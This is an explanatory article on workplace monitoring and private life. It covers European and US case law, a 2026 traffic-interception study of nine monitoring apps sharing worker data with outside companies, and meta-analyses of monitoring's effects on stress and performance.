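# AI monitoring of employees and their private lives

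## How monitoring at work reaches private life

Employee monitoring means watching, recording or measuring what workers do, today mostly electronically. According to the review *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026), employers monitor to check productivity, protect sensitive assets, enforce workplace rules and meet legal duties. Their methods include cameras, activity sensors, logs of email and phone calls, and checks on social media. Employers now do much of this with monitoring software, which records what workers do on a computer or phone, or where they are.

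Employers wanted to watch work closely long before computers existed. *More Than Monitoring* (Munn, 2024) traces this from the nineteenth-century factories that Marx described to Frederick Taylor's "scientific management", which timed and streamlined each movement of a job. Munn finds that monitoring is now more finely detailed, follows workers from device to device through the day, and uses software that easily assembles the results into reports for managers. When one of those devices is a phone, monitoring can also follow workers home. Three of the nine products in *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026) can collect location at any time, even while the app runs in the background and possibly after the worker has clocked out.

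Monitoring easily picks up off-duty data, meaning information about a worker that arises outside working time or has nothing to do with the job, regardless of who owns the device that collected it. Where the worker lives strongly affects whether an employer may collect this data and how it may use it.

### Collection, score, action

The tools vary, but the cases follow the same sequence. A device or an outside source collects data about a worker. Software turns the data into a score or an inference (a conclusion about a person drawn from other data). Someone then acts on the result, for instance by changing a shift, withholding a bonus or ending a contract. Lawyers call this last step an automated decision when software makes it with little or no human judgement.

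ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know* (2026) describes the experience of Lannie Duong, a pharmacist whose clinic tracked the length of her phone calls and appointments. In performance evaluations, managers asked why she took so long with each patient. The time figures did not show that her patients had chronic conditions such as diabetes and heart disease, or that she often had to bring in an interpreter. Duong went on medical leave, began trying to organise a union, and says the clinic ended her employment after the leave. A phone log and an appointment calendar could produce such figures without AI.

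The sequence can also stop at data collection. Cornelius König, a psychologist at Saarland University, describes in Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* companies that gather terabytes of data simply because they have the technology, and then have no idea what to do with them. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026), writing for the European Commission's research centre, find digital monitoring more common in the EU than algorithmic management, the use of software to do a manager's tasks, and argue against treating monitoring as a mere part of algorithmic management. Unused data can still do harm because they stay available for purposes nobody had in mind at the start, a drift that Munn discusses as "function creep".

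The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, surveyed managers about algorithmic management, including tools that set targets, keep leaderboards and sanction poor performance. The managers worried most often about who is accountable when a decision is wrong. NELP, an American group that campaigns for workers' rights, makes a similar complaint in *When 'Bossware' Manages Workers*, saying that employers use these tools for pay, staffing and discipline, often with no recourse for the people they wrong.

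Private life enters the sequence by four routes.

- The home becomes the workplace. An employer with access to the camera on a work-issued laptop can see into the room where the employee lives.
- Workers use a personal phone or account for the job. The Spanish pizza chain Telepizza required delivery drivers to install an app on their own phones so that it could locate them, until a court declared the scheme unlawful in 2021, as the law-firm alliance behind L&E Global's *Can an Employee's Mobile Phone Location be Reviewed* recounts.
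- The employer buys or searches for outside data. Background-check tools, which draw on a person's life beyond the job, are among the more than 550 products in a database of workplace technology that Munn cites.
- Software infers private facts from data gathered at work. An Australian mining company used headbands that track brainwaves to combat fatigue, and a reading of fatigue can also reflect how someone has slept.

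A mining company found that headbands monitoring its workers helped cut fatigue-related accidents to almost zero, so employers can have a good reason for intrusive monitoring. Much of the law on monitoring is about when such a reason justifies the intrusion.

### What AI adds, and what it does not

For a long time, employers could store every email and record every call, but somebody had to go through them, which limited monitoring. AI removes much of that limit, because programs can now sort text, speech, images and patterns of behaviour across a whole workforce. In 2026 Burger King announced Patty, a chatbot built into headsets that tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you. Doing the same with human supervisors would have required one at every till, which no chain could have afforded.

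Employers can also use AI to make predictions about workers. Wilneida Negrón, of the labour nonprofit Coworker, told the Associated Press that employers can now compile "dossiers" on workers and use them to punish people or to try to predict what they will do. An employer who relies on a prediction acts on something the worker has not yet done, or has not told anyone. The prediction may be wrong, and the worker may have no way to find out that it exists.

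Many products sold as AI do much less than this. On its product page, *AI Employee Monitoring Software*, WebWork offers an add-on that gives employees ratings such as "Positive", "Attention Needed" and "Irregular Activity Risk". The inputs it lists are activity levels, idle time and app usage, which older programs could already count. WorkTime's AI suggests whether a new app or website should be labelled "productive", and the company says that it records no keystrokes, screenshots or private messages. The OECD notes that algorithmic management tools are "not necessarily AI-powered".

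Munn objects that monitoring software tends to treat activity, such as clicks, time in approved apps and tasks logged, as productivity. These records don't capture thinking or calming an upset colleague, so an "Attention Needed" rating based on idle time will miss this work just as the idle-time counter did. Simple tools can also intrude on private life. The case that set Europe's standard for private life at work involved a chat program, some charts and a printer, but no AI.

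### Bărbulescu v. Romania

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. The Convention binds the member states of the Council of Europe, a larger body than the EU. The European Court of Human Rights, which interprets the Convention, gave its main ruling on the monitoring of workers' messages in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017).

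Bogdan Bărbulescu was a sales engineer at a private company in Bucharest. At the company's request, he set up a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' enquiries, in addition to his existing personal account. He had signed a copy of the company's rules, which banned personal use of its computers but did not mention monitoring of communications. In early July 2007, the company circulated a notice saying that it had dismissed one of his colleagues, partly for private use of the internet and telephone, and that it would monitor staff misconduct. Bărbulescu signed the notice sometime between 3 and 13 July, and the company recorded his messages in real time from 5 July.

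On the afternoon of 13 July, a Romanian company called in an employee and showed him charts that put his internet use above his colleagues'. He replied in writing that he had used Messenger only for work. Fifty minutes later the company confronted him with a 45-page transcript of his messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. Five of the messages came from his personal account. The company dismissed him on 1 August. Two Romanian courts upheld the dismissal, reasoning that reading the messages was the only way to check his claim that they were about work.

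A first panel of judges in Strasbourg sided with Romania in 2016, by six votes to one. The Grand Chamber, the Court's highest formation, reversed that decision in September 2017 by eleven votes to six. The judges doubted how much privacy Bărbulescu could reasonably have expected under such strict rules, but they held that an employer's instructions cannot "reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". They reasoned in part that most people form many of their relationships with the outside world through work.

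Because the Convention binds states and not companies, the Court asked whether Romania's courts had properly weighed his privacy against the company's interest in running its business. It set out what a national court should examine in such a case:

1. whether the employer told the worker, clearly and in advance, that it might monitor communications, and in what way;
2. how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered only the flow of messages or also their content, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results;
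3. what legitimate reasons the employer had, with weightier reasons needed for reading content;
4. whether a less intrusive method would have served the purpose;
5. what consequences the worker suffered, and whether the employer used the results for the aim it had declared;
6. what safeguards the worker had, in particular a bar on reading content without prior warning.

The worker must also be able to take the matter to a court that can apply these tests. The Romanian courts fell short on nearly all of them. They never established whether Bărbulescu was warned before the recording began, or considered how much of his correspondence the company had captured. One of them cited possible damage to IT systems and leaks of trade secrets, which the Strasbourg judges rejected as theoretical because nobody had suggested that he caused any such risk. Neither Romanian court gave weight to his dismissal.

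Although Bărbulescu won, the Court awarded him only €1,365 for costs. It rejected his claim for nearly €60,000 in lost wages because it found no causal link between that loss and the violation. The six dissenting judges largely accepted the general principles but objected that the majority had looked only at the employment courts. Romanian law also allowed Bărbulescu to bring a data protection claim and a civil suit for damages, and he had tried neither.

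Employers can still monitor workers after the judgment, sometimes even in secret. The European Court of Human Rights' *Surveillance at workplace* (2022), a factsheet on its case law, includes several later cases that workers lost. In one, Spanish supermarket employees had no warning of the hidden cameras that caught them, but the Court accepted that a reasonable suspicion of serious theft justified the secrecy. In another, a Portuguese medical representative lost his job over data from a GPS device in his company car. The device also logged private journeys, but he had known about it, and the Portuguese appeal court had relied only on the distances driven. The Court mostly checks whether national judges carefully weighed the employer's interests against the worker's privacy.

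European human rights law can protect a worker whose employer uses phone records to track him, as *Guyvan v. Ukraine* (2025), a European Court of Human Rights case, illustrates. Petro Guyvan's employer paid for his phone and let him use it for private calls if he covered certain costs himself. In 2015 the company suspected that he had been abroad on days when he was registered as at work. It asked the phone operator for more than a year of roaming records, which showed the countries he had called from and the numbers at the other end, and then dismissed him for absence. Nobody read or listened to anything he had said, and the case involved no AI. Ukrainian courts at three levels held that the records were not even his personal data. The European Court unanimously disagreed. It found that the company had a right to billing data to divide up the costs, but had used the data for an unrelated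 purpose, to find out where he was, and that no Ukrainian court had applied the *Bărbulescu* tests to that use.

### The American starting point

An American worker in Bărbulescu's position would have a much weaker privacy claim. Employers in the United States usually own the computer and run the accounts on it, which tends to decide privacy disputes in their favour. In 1993, after Nissan retrieved, printed and read employees' emails, a California appeal court ruled that the employees had no reasonable expectation of privacy and that the company could dismiss people for personal use of its email system. Federal law gives some protection to electronic messages, but the country has no comprehensive privacy statute. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, advises anyone using a work-issued machine to assume they are being monitored in some way.

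Employment at will widens the gap between American and European workers' protections. By default, an employer in every state except Montana may dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or a specific law forbids the reason. Laws against discrimination and retaliation for union activity are examples. The Romanian company had to hold a disciplinary procedure and produce evidence, which is how Bărbulescu came to see the transcript. An American employer can generally act on a monitoring score without showing it to the worker or explaining the decision, and a worker who never learns of the score cannot challenge it.

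### Three kinds of legal limit

The weakest legal limit on monitoring is a duty to tell workers about it. Since May 2022, New York has required private employers to give notice before they monitor employees' phone, email or internet use. Workers who know about the monitoring can keep private messages off monitored devices, but a notice law like this gives them no right to refuse, and an at-will employee who objects may lose the job.

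A stricter approach makes the employer justify the collection. The *Bărbulescu* tests do this, as does the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which requires a legal ground for every use of such data. This protection depends on someone examining the justification, which can take a long time. Bărbulescu waited ten years from his dismissal to the final judgment.

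Legislators can also ban a practice outright, even when the employer has a good reason for it and announces it openly. The EU's AI Act, for example, bars employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except on medical or safety grounds. A ban removes the need to weigh competing interests, but it may leave out similar practices. Many monitoring tools contain no AI, as the OECD points out, so a law about AI does not cover them. It also would not cover the roaming records that led to Guyvan's dismissal.

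## Nine monitoring apps tested in 2026

Guyvan's employer got his roaming records from the phone company it paid. Employers that use monitoring software also rely on an outside company to hold data about their staff. In *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (May 2026), Levi Kaplan, Stephanie Nguyen, David Choffnes, Alan Mislove, Seth Frotman and Erie Meyer reported where nine of these companies send some of that data. Nguyen, who led the investigation, was previously chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law.

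The nine apps tested were Apploye, Buddy Punch, Deputy, Desklog, Hubstaff, Monitask, Time Doctor 2, VeriClock and When I Work. The companies that make them say their customers include Tesla, Ticketmaster and Ben & Jerry's (Feiner, 2026, *Meta and Google get data from the app your boss uses to track you*).

### What the software records

Of the nine products, Deputy and When I Work mainly schedule shifts and let people clock in, often from a phone. Hubstaff, Monitask and Time Doctor also run on people's computers while they work. GAO's *Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, lists screenshots, keystrokes and mouse movement as what such software captures from office workers. Drivers are more likely to face location tracking and sensors for speed and braking.

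According to Time Doctor's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the desktop app can record when people start and finish work, which tasks they work on, and which applications and websites they use, and it can take screenshots. The employer chooses which features to switch on, for the whole workforce or for one person, so two workers with the same app may be monitored very differently.

Counting keystrokes is much less intrusive than recording them, because a program that records them (a keylogger) stores the text itself, which might be a password or a message to a doctor. Hubstaff's help page *Activity & tracking* says that the company stores only whether there was any input during a given second, not which keys were pressed or where the mouse was clicked.

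Many products also classify applications and websites as productive or unproductive. The same site can be either, depending on the job. Hubstaff's *Idle Time vs. Unproductive Time*, a guide for managers, gives the example of a video editor who spends much of the day on YouTube. If the software applied one list to everybody, the editor would look like one of the least productive people on the team. Hubstaff says it classifies sites by role for this reason.

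On a phone, the software can use the GPS receiver, which gives the worker's location, and the accelerometer and gyroscope, which register movement.

### How an activity percentage works

Hubstaff divides working time into blocks of ten minutes, or 600 seconds. It marks a second as active if it detects a key press or any use of the mouse, and then calculates:

activity percentage = active seconds ÷ 600 × 100

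Monitask uses a different rule, described in its *How activity levels are calculated*. It splits the ten minutes into 60 ten-second windows and counts a window as active if it contains any input. Neither calculation involves AI. The table applies both rules to four invented stretches of work.

| Ten minutes of work | Hubstaff's rule | Monitask's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Typing without a break | 600 of 600 seconds: 100% | 60 of 60 windows: 100% |
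| Reading a contract, scrolling for one second in every 20 | 30 of 600 seconds: 5% | 30 of 60 windows: 50% |
| A nine-minute phone call, then a minute of typed notes | 60 of 600 seconds: 10% | 6 of 60 windows: 10% |
| A ten-minute phone call without notes | 0 of 600 seconds: 0% | 0 of 60 windows: 0% |

Both rules measure keyboard and mouse input, so they record a phone call the same way as time away from the desk. Reading scores slightly higher because readers scroll. The reader in the second row gets 5% from one product and 50% from the other for identical work, so an activity percentage means little to a manager who doesn't know which rule produced it.

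Monitask wrongly tells managers that a level of 30% means the person used the keyboard or mouse for only three minutes out of ten. Under its own rule, 30% means that 18 of the 60 windows contained some input, which could be as little as 18 key presses.

Employers who use Hubstaff can set its idle timer to 5, 10 or 20 minutes. In the company's example, someone reads a PDF for 12 minutes, touches the mouse, and gets a notice that they have been idle for 12 minutes. They can keep the time on their timesheet with an "idle" label or discard it. Employers can also set the software to discard idle time automatically, so someone paid by the tracked hour could lose pay for reading a document.

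Hubstaff is fairly open about these weaknesses. It discourages quotas based on activity rates and says that people who score 25% and 75% can both be working productively. It advises managers to compare people with their own past scores and with colleagues in similar jobs. But it also gives "healthy" ranges, such as 40–60% for a normal full day, and says that anything under 20% is uncommon and deserves a closer look. The guide's example of a salesperson on calls scores about 10%, so someone who spends all day on the phone would always fall in the range that managers should look into.

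That closer look may well involve more intrusive data. Monitask recommends checking an employee's screenshots as the best way to tell whether they are productive, while Hubstaff advises managers to open screenshots only if other checks leave something unexplained. A screenshot captures whatever is on the screen, including a private message or a bank statement. A crude score that contains nothing private can therefore still lead a manager to see a worker's private affairs.

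### How the researchers ran the test

All the data described so far goes to the employer. The researchers used four steps to find out what also goes to outsiders.

1. They read each vendor's public terms and privacy policy, to see which outside companies it named as recipients of data.
2. They signed up on each platform as an employer, using a trial account, and set up the software for workers.
3. They logged in as a worker and as a manager, through a web browser and through the mobile app.
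4. They ran HTTP Toolkit, an open-source program that intercepts internet traffic, and recorded what the websites and apps sent out and who received it.

Outside companies receive data in this way because websites and apps often contain their code, for instance to count visitors, run a support chat or measure whether an advertisement worked. When a page loads, this code makes the user's device contact the outside company. Nguyen writes in a follow-up essay, *Worker's Data Should Not be a Business Asset*, that many of the trackers were the same ones that consumer websites use. The trackers probably can't distinguish a worker clocking in from a customer shopping.

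Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who reviewed the report, told Northeastern Global News (*Companies share workers' information with third-party firms like Google and Facebook*) that earlier research had included very little hard measurement of where worker data goes. Intercepting traffic gives good evidence of where it goes because the results don't depend on what a company chooses to disclose.

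The method also can't detect data that a vendor's servers pass on later without involving the user's device, so the results may understate the sharing. The researchers used trial accounts they had created themselves, with no real employees. The nine products are widely used but are not a random sample, so the results don't show how common the practice is across the industry.

### What left the apps

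All nine products sent identifying data to outside companies in a single session. The data included first and last names, email addresses and the employer's name. The researchers counted 121 instances, with Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the mobile advertising company AppLovin among the recipients. Of these, 104 were in web browsers and 39 in mobile apps, and the counts overlap because some companies received the same data by both routes.

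Of the 121 instances, 76 came from managers' accounts and 45 from ordinary workers' accounts, an average of five per product for workers. The researchers don't explain the difference. A likely reason is that vendors hope to turn managers on free trials into paying customers, so their marketing tools track managers most closely. The finding is therefore somewhat less dramatic for workers than the total of 121 suggests, although the practice occurred in every product in the sample.

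Some products sent email addresses to as many as six outside companies. An email address can be used to link information about a person because people use the same one for many accounts. Data brokers (companies that trade in personal information) sell "data append" services, which take an email address and add a name, home address or phone number from other sources. A recipient could also add the person's employer to a profile it already holds.

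The researchers separately counted the outside domains that received data about online activity, which covers IP addresses (which identify an internet connection), device details, unique identifiers and web pages visited. This data went to 145 outside domains across the nine products, with between 14 and 54 for each product. The domains included linkedin.com, bing.com and yandex.com, which belongs to a Russian search company.

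The published count covers 145 domains, which can't belong to hundreds of companies. Some share an owner, as google.com and googletagmanager.com do, and many of the owners aren't data brokers. For example, stripe.com belongs to a payment processor, which a vendor may need to charge its customers. The count therefore doesn't support Northeastern University's press release, which described the recipients as "hundreds of outside data brokers and big tech companies". *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (Bussewitz, 2026), an Associated Press article, repeats the figure.

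Only Hubstaff and Time Doctor named specific recipients of data in their public documents, and the test found others that neither had listed. An employer could not have used the other seven companies' documents to tell staff where their data was going, and managers could not have used them to find out where their own data was going.

### Location and motion sensors

The researchers found that three of the apps can track a worker's location in the background. They wrote only that this tracking could "potentially" continue after the worker clocks out, and they did not report any case of an employer doing this. Some later accounts are less careful. *'Bossware' Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data*, a summary from Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, one of the institutions behind the report, omits the word "potentially".

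Three of the nine apps let the employer choose whether workers must grant access to their phone's motion sensors before clocking in. This finding has also been misreported, with Bussewitz and the Vanderbilt summary both writing that the three apps require access.

Still, these features matter a lot when the phone belongs to the worker. Nguyen writes that employers often ask people to install monitoring tools on personal devices, and that workers have documented an app that kept recording their speed and sudden stops after their shift. That example comes from outside the nine-app test. The researchers also warn that movement data could lead to wrong conclusions about a worker's health or fitness.

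### What nobody observed

The researchers observed data going to outside companies, but they did not observe anyone using it against a worker, whether to refuse a job, cut pay or set a price.

The report does describe ways this could happen. Outside companies might combine workplace data with consumer data and create what it calls a "shadow 'worker reputation economy'" that follows people from job to job. Advertisers might infer that a worker is distracted or wants to leave. If such information influenced a hiring or firing decision, the US Fair Credit Reporting Act might apply. That law covers consumer reports, which are reports on a person that outside companies compile for such decisions.

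For these scenarios to happen, a recipient would have to keep the data, recognise that it concerns somebody's work, draw a conclusion and then sell it to someone who makes decisions about that person. The open questions in Northeastern University's *Future Research* include how data brokers currently use worker data, whether it sells for more than consumer data, and whether vendors use it to train AI models. Nguyen told Feiner that the team wants its next work to include following the trail further.

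### The vendors' replies

Four of the nine companies replied when the researchers sent them the findings. When I Work asked them to send the findings again, and Hubstaff said it would respond by 21 May. Time Doctor's reply came from a chatbot. Deputy's chief technology officer, Ciaran Hale, said that the company practises data minimisation (sharing only the data that a purpose requires) and that the "vast majority" of what its vendors receive does not identify anyone. Some of that data may therefore identify people.

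Hale went further in a statement to The Verge, arguing that the researchers had confused marketing cookies on Deputy's public website with its secure application for employees. Nguyen answered that the team had followed the whole path a worker takes, starting by visiting deputy.com and clicking the log-in button, and that names, emails and company names went to outside companies whenever anyone used the application. The type of data supports Nguyen's account, because a marketing cookie on a public page would not normally reveal a visitor's name and employer.

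Time Doctor gave the most specific denial. After The Verge published its article, spokesperson Laura Ramsay said that the company does not share "employee monitoring data", such as activity records, screenshots and web usage, with advertising platforms or data brokers. She said that Time Doctor uses standard marketing tools, including Meta's, and that the recipients in the study were either such tools or documented sub-processors (contractors that handle personal data for the company).

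Ramsay responded to a narrower charge than the one the researchers made. They reported that names, email addresses and employers went to outside companies. A vendor can send these account details to Facebook without sharing any screenshots. Nothing in the published findings contradicts what Ramsay said about screenshots and activity records.

Her claim about web usage is harder to judge, because the researchers list web pages visited among the data that all nine products transmitted. A tracker normally reports the page that contains it, which here would probably be one of Time Doctor's own pages. The software compiles a separate log of websites for the employer, and the findings don't show that this log went anywhere else.

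Time Doctor's own documents support the researchers on account details. Its help site says its list of sub-processors covers all vendors with whom it shares "personal or sensitive data", and the marketing vendors on that list include Facebook and Google AdWords. The privacy policy, updated in June 2026, allows the company to send names, email addresses, IP addresses and mobile advertising identifiers to service providers for several purposes, including marketing and advertising for Time Doctor. The company also gets information back from marketing providers like Meta and Google, such as the market segment a person belongs to.

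Time Doctor's *Cookie Notice* (2024) applies to products "deployed by your organization" as well as to its public website. It covers marketing cookies, including some set by third parties, and does not limit them to the website. The company says it asks for consent to all cookies except the necessary ones. Nguyen doubts that consent means much when the employer requires the software.

The contract with employers seems stricter. In Time Doctor's *Customer DPA* (2023), a data processing agreement, the company promises not to "sell" or "share" personal data covered by California's privacy law. That law defines sharing as passing data on for advertising that targets people based on their activity across different companies' sites and services. But the promise covers only data that Time Doctor handles on the employer's behalf, and the company treats users' log-in details as data it controls itself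 in its privacy policy.

A worker's email address could fall into either category, because the employer may supply it and the worker then logs in with it. If it counts as a log-in detail, the promise to the employer doesn't protect it. The vendor could then lawfully treat the address as its own to use, even if the employer's contract forbids sharing staff data for advertising.

The researchers want lawmakers to ban the sale and sharing of worker data, unlimited retention, and the collection of sensitive data. A ban on all sharing would be hard to apply literally, because a vendor can hardly run an online service without a host. Time Doctor's list of sub-processors, for example, includes Amazon's cloud hosting and Stripe as well as Facebook. Nguyen's essay offers a workable rule that would forbid using worker data for anything beyond "the immediate provision of the service". Hosting and payment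 processing could continue, but a vendor could no longer pass a worker's email address to an advertising company to promote its own product.

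## What monitoring does to performance and stress

Since the 1980s, psychologists have found that monitoring employees brings, on average, no gain in performance and a small rise in stress, with large differences between workplaces. Yet employers buy activity scores partly because they expect people to work harder when monitored. Psychologists have rarely studied monitoring that continues after work.

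### What the pooled studies found

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. It includes 63 studies, the oldest from 1986. Some compared monitored people with unmonitored ones, and others asked workers how closely their employer monitored them. The meta-analysis covers job satisfaction, stress, performance and counterproductive behaviour, which means breaking an organisation's rules or harming it, for instance by working less than agreed, wasting resources or humiliating colleagues.

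| Outcome | Samples | People | Average correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1. Suppose that a company monitors half its staff and that half of all staff feel stressed. If the correlation between monitoring and stress were 0, 50 of every 100 workers in each group would feel stressed. With a small correlation of 0.10, 55 of every 100 monitored workers would feel stressed, against 45 of every 100 others. That difference is too small for a manager to notice in a team of ten, but in a workforce of 100,000 it would affect thousands of people.

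Siegel and colleagues predicted, before they collected the data, that monitoring would be associated with better performance, as an earlier meta-analysis by Backhaus (2019) had found. Their result was practically zero, and the confidence interval included an average gain of 0.03 at most, so a shortage of data doesn't explain why they found no meaningful gain.

The effects vary widely between studies. For stress, the team estimated that the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.18 across studies, which is larger than the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, monitoring is associated with less stress in roughly a quarter of settings. For performance, the standard deviation is 0.10, so monitoring probably improves performance slightly in some workplaces and reduces it slightly in others.

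Daniel Ravid of the University of New Mexico and colleagues published another meta-analysis in *Personnel Psychology* in 2022. It covered 94 studies, according to *Response to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Request* (Bernhardt, Kresge and Feng, 2023), a submission from a labour research centre at Berkeley. Scientific American reports that the studies involved more than 23,000 people, including call-centre staff, office workers and police officers on patrol. Ravid's team also found no correlation between monitoring and performance, and more stress with every type of monitoring. The two teams probably used many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

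König (2024) reviewed several strands of research in *Electronic Monitoring at Work* and came to the same conclusion, suggesting that the numbers may be small because monitoring has opposite effects that cancel out. For example, it might push someone to answer more calls but also make them resentful enough to take less care over each one.

### Does monitoring cause the stress?

Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between monitoring and stress in field studies of real workplaces, but 0.00 in laboratory studies. They think laboratory studies probably underestimate the effect. Laboratory tasks are short, and the participants' jobs don't depend on them. In one experiment they mention, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, which is very different from having a manager read your statistics for years.

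The field studies have a different weakness. Nearly all the laboratory studies were experiments, in which researchers decided who was monitored, but only three of the field studies were. The rest compared people whose employers had already decided whom to monitor. Much of this research took place in call centres, where staff may also have scripts, quotas and angry customers, any of which could cause stress that looks like an effect of monitoring.

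Surveys have the same problem. *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* (2026), a policy brief from the California Labor Lab at the University of California, San Francisco, cites a finding that 56% of monitored workers feel stressed at work, compared with 40% of unmonitored workers. If the two groups were the same size, the gap would equal a correlation of 0.16, the same as in the field studies. A 2024 study of more than 3,500 Canadian workers, described in Scientific American, linked feeling watched to more pressure and less autonomy. People who are already unhappy at work may also be quicker to feel watched.

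It therefore seems likely that monitoring causes some stress, but nobody has measured well how much. How an employer uses the data appears to matter more than whether it monitors at all. Where the system gave workers feedback, Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress and −0.31 with job satisfaction. Without feedback, the correlations were −0.02 and −0.10. In the imaginary company above, a correlation of 0.27 would be a gap of 27 stressed workers in every 100. Monitoring also had a stronger negative correlation with satisfaction where there were performance targets (−0.25) than where there were none (−0.08). The team had not planned the feedback comparison in advance, so it needs confirming.

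Half of the pooled studies date from 2009 or earlier, before the mass move to working from home. Most of those older studies provide little evidence about software that takes screenshots on employees' computers at home.

### Why people resist

Agency theory, from economics, supports employers who expect monitoring to raise output. An employer can't specify or see everything a worker does, so a self-interested worker can do less than agreed without risking their salary, and monitoring makes that harder. Frey objected in 1993, in work that Siegel and colleagues cite, that monitoring also signals mistrust and that people may respond by making less effort.

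The figure for counterproductive behaviour fits Frey's objection slightly better. Employers introduce monitoring partly to catch this behaviour, yet monitored workers reported a little more of it. The studies, which include one by Thiel and colleagues on deviance at work, relied on workers' reports about themselves or their colleagues. Only one took place in a laboratory, so some employers may have started monitoring because staff were already breaking the rules.

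Experiments show cause more clearly, but they usually measure attitudes and intentions. In 2024 Schlund and Zitek compared monitoring by algorithms with monitoring by people. According to *AI Surveillance in the Workplace Linked to Employee Resistance, Turnover*, from SHRM, the American association of human resources managers, participants monitored by an algorithm felt less autonomous, complained more, performed worse and were more inclined to quit. The headline's "turnover" overstates the last finding, because intending to quit is much easier than quitting.

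Participants resisted less when the researchers told them the AI tool would give them feedback to help them develop. According to Zitek, people object when an evaluation seems to come automatically from the data and they can't put it in context. Lannie Duong, the pharmacist whose managers questioned the length of her appointments, had this problem even though producing her clinic's figures didn't require AI.

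The findings that feedback can help workers and that it is associated with more stress could both hold if the effect depends on whom the feedback serves. A private tip after a meeting may be less stressful than a ranking that a manager also reads. *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025), a summary from the German university FAU, describes a test of part of this idea. Wolff, Niessen and colleagues had 886 people react to written scenarios. When managers had access to the data, participants felt a greater invasion of privacy, were more anxious about being evaluated and were less willing to accept the system. Siegel and colleagues could not check this against their pool because too few studies had examined how monitoring for workers' own development affects stress or satisfaction.

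In *It's Always a Losing Game*, Sum, Shi and Fox (2024) studied how people respond to monitoring. They coded 200 posts written between 2019 and 2022 on nine work-related Reddit forums, and interviewed ten workers and managers. People complained to each other, used technical tricks to disguise their activity, deliberately worked slowly, or left. They also said that the technology made managers more paranoid about their staff.

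These posts aren't a fair sample of workers. The largest share, 70 of the 200, came from the forum r/antiwork, and the researchers left out posts that had drawn few comments. But they do show how resistance can spoil the data that employers rely on. Ravid mentions people who tap the keyboard now and then while reading a book at lunch. Under Monitask's rule, one tap every ten seconds would make ten minutes of reading look like perfect work.

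### When monitoring has helped

Employers also monitor for reasons other than productivity, such as safety and protecting company property. The average effect of zero on performance is not evidence of whether monitoring achieves those goals.

Security is the clearest example of a benefit that none of the four outcomes Siegel and colleagues examined would capture. A company may log who opens which files to find one dishonest employee among thousands, or to work out how a leak happened. A security team can reasonably defend such logs whatever the research on productivity has found. The argument is much weaker for a program that counts mouse movements, because inactivity is poor evidence of theft.

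Some field studies did find better work. In *The Invisible Eye?*, Bhave found from call-centre records that employees had better call quality when supervisors used the monitoring system to assess them more often. All of these employees were already monitored, so the study can't show whether monitoring was better than no monitoring. In a field experiment that Gosnell and colleagues published in 2020, airline captains saved the most fuel when they had a specific target to meet.

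Fuel use is easy to measure, and the airline wants to reduce it. Monitoring seems more likely to work under those conditions than when a company uses keyboard input as a measure of good work. The headbands that helped an Australian mining company cut fatigue-related accidents also had a narrow purpose, and miners share an interest in staying awake around heavy machinery. Siegel and colleagues left out the many studies of electronic monitoring of hand-washing in hospitals because hand-washing is a single, well-defined behaviour, so their average may miss some of the cases in which monitoring is most useful.

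Monitoring can achieve its aim and still cause harm elsewhere. In a 2020 study described by Scientific American, truck drivers whose employers monitored their hours electronically were less likely to exceed the daily limit but more likely to crash. One possible reason is that drivers who can't misreport their hours rush to finish before they reach the limit. The effects of monitoring can also fade. König points to growing evidence that body cameras don't significantly change how police officers behave in the long run, and thinks that workers get used to monitoring and return to their normal routines.

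The most useful evidence on remote work comes from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. In a 2024 study, researchers looked at what happened when workers could turn off the monitoring software. The productivity of top performers fell by nearly 20% when they got this freedom without any explanation, but it didn't fall when the researchers told them they had earned it through their excellent work.

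The 20% drop may not require monitoring software, because the second result shows that a short message could achieve the same thing, at least among people who were already very good. The researchers concluded that companies might get more from spending money on good managers than on monitoring software. Ravid's meta-analysis also supports explaining monitoring to workers. Those who understood how their employer monitored them and what it would do with the data felt more fairly treated and were more satisfied with their jobs.

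### How many employers do it

Estimates of how common monitoring is vary widely. In a 2024 US survey by Hertel-Fernandez, published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, over 68% of workers reported some form of electronic monitoring, with higher levels among Black and Hispanic workers than among white workers. The Institute for Corporate Productivity, a research firm, reported that only 6% of large companies said in 2023 that they used employee surveillance tools.

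Both figures can be roughly right. A barcode scanner that times a warehouse worker counts as electronic monitoring, but a company may regard it as a stock-control system. Managers also probably dislike the word "surveillance". A 2022 New York Times investigation, which didn't depend on how companies describe themselves, found that eight of the ten largest private employers in the US tracked the productivity of individual workers. The 68% figure is more useful for judging how many people monitoring affects, but it doesn't mean that two thirds of workers have software taking pictures of their screens. The California Labor Lab still relied on the 2024 survey in its August 2026 brief.

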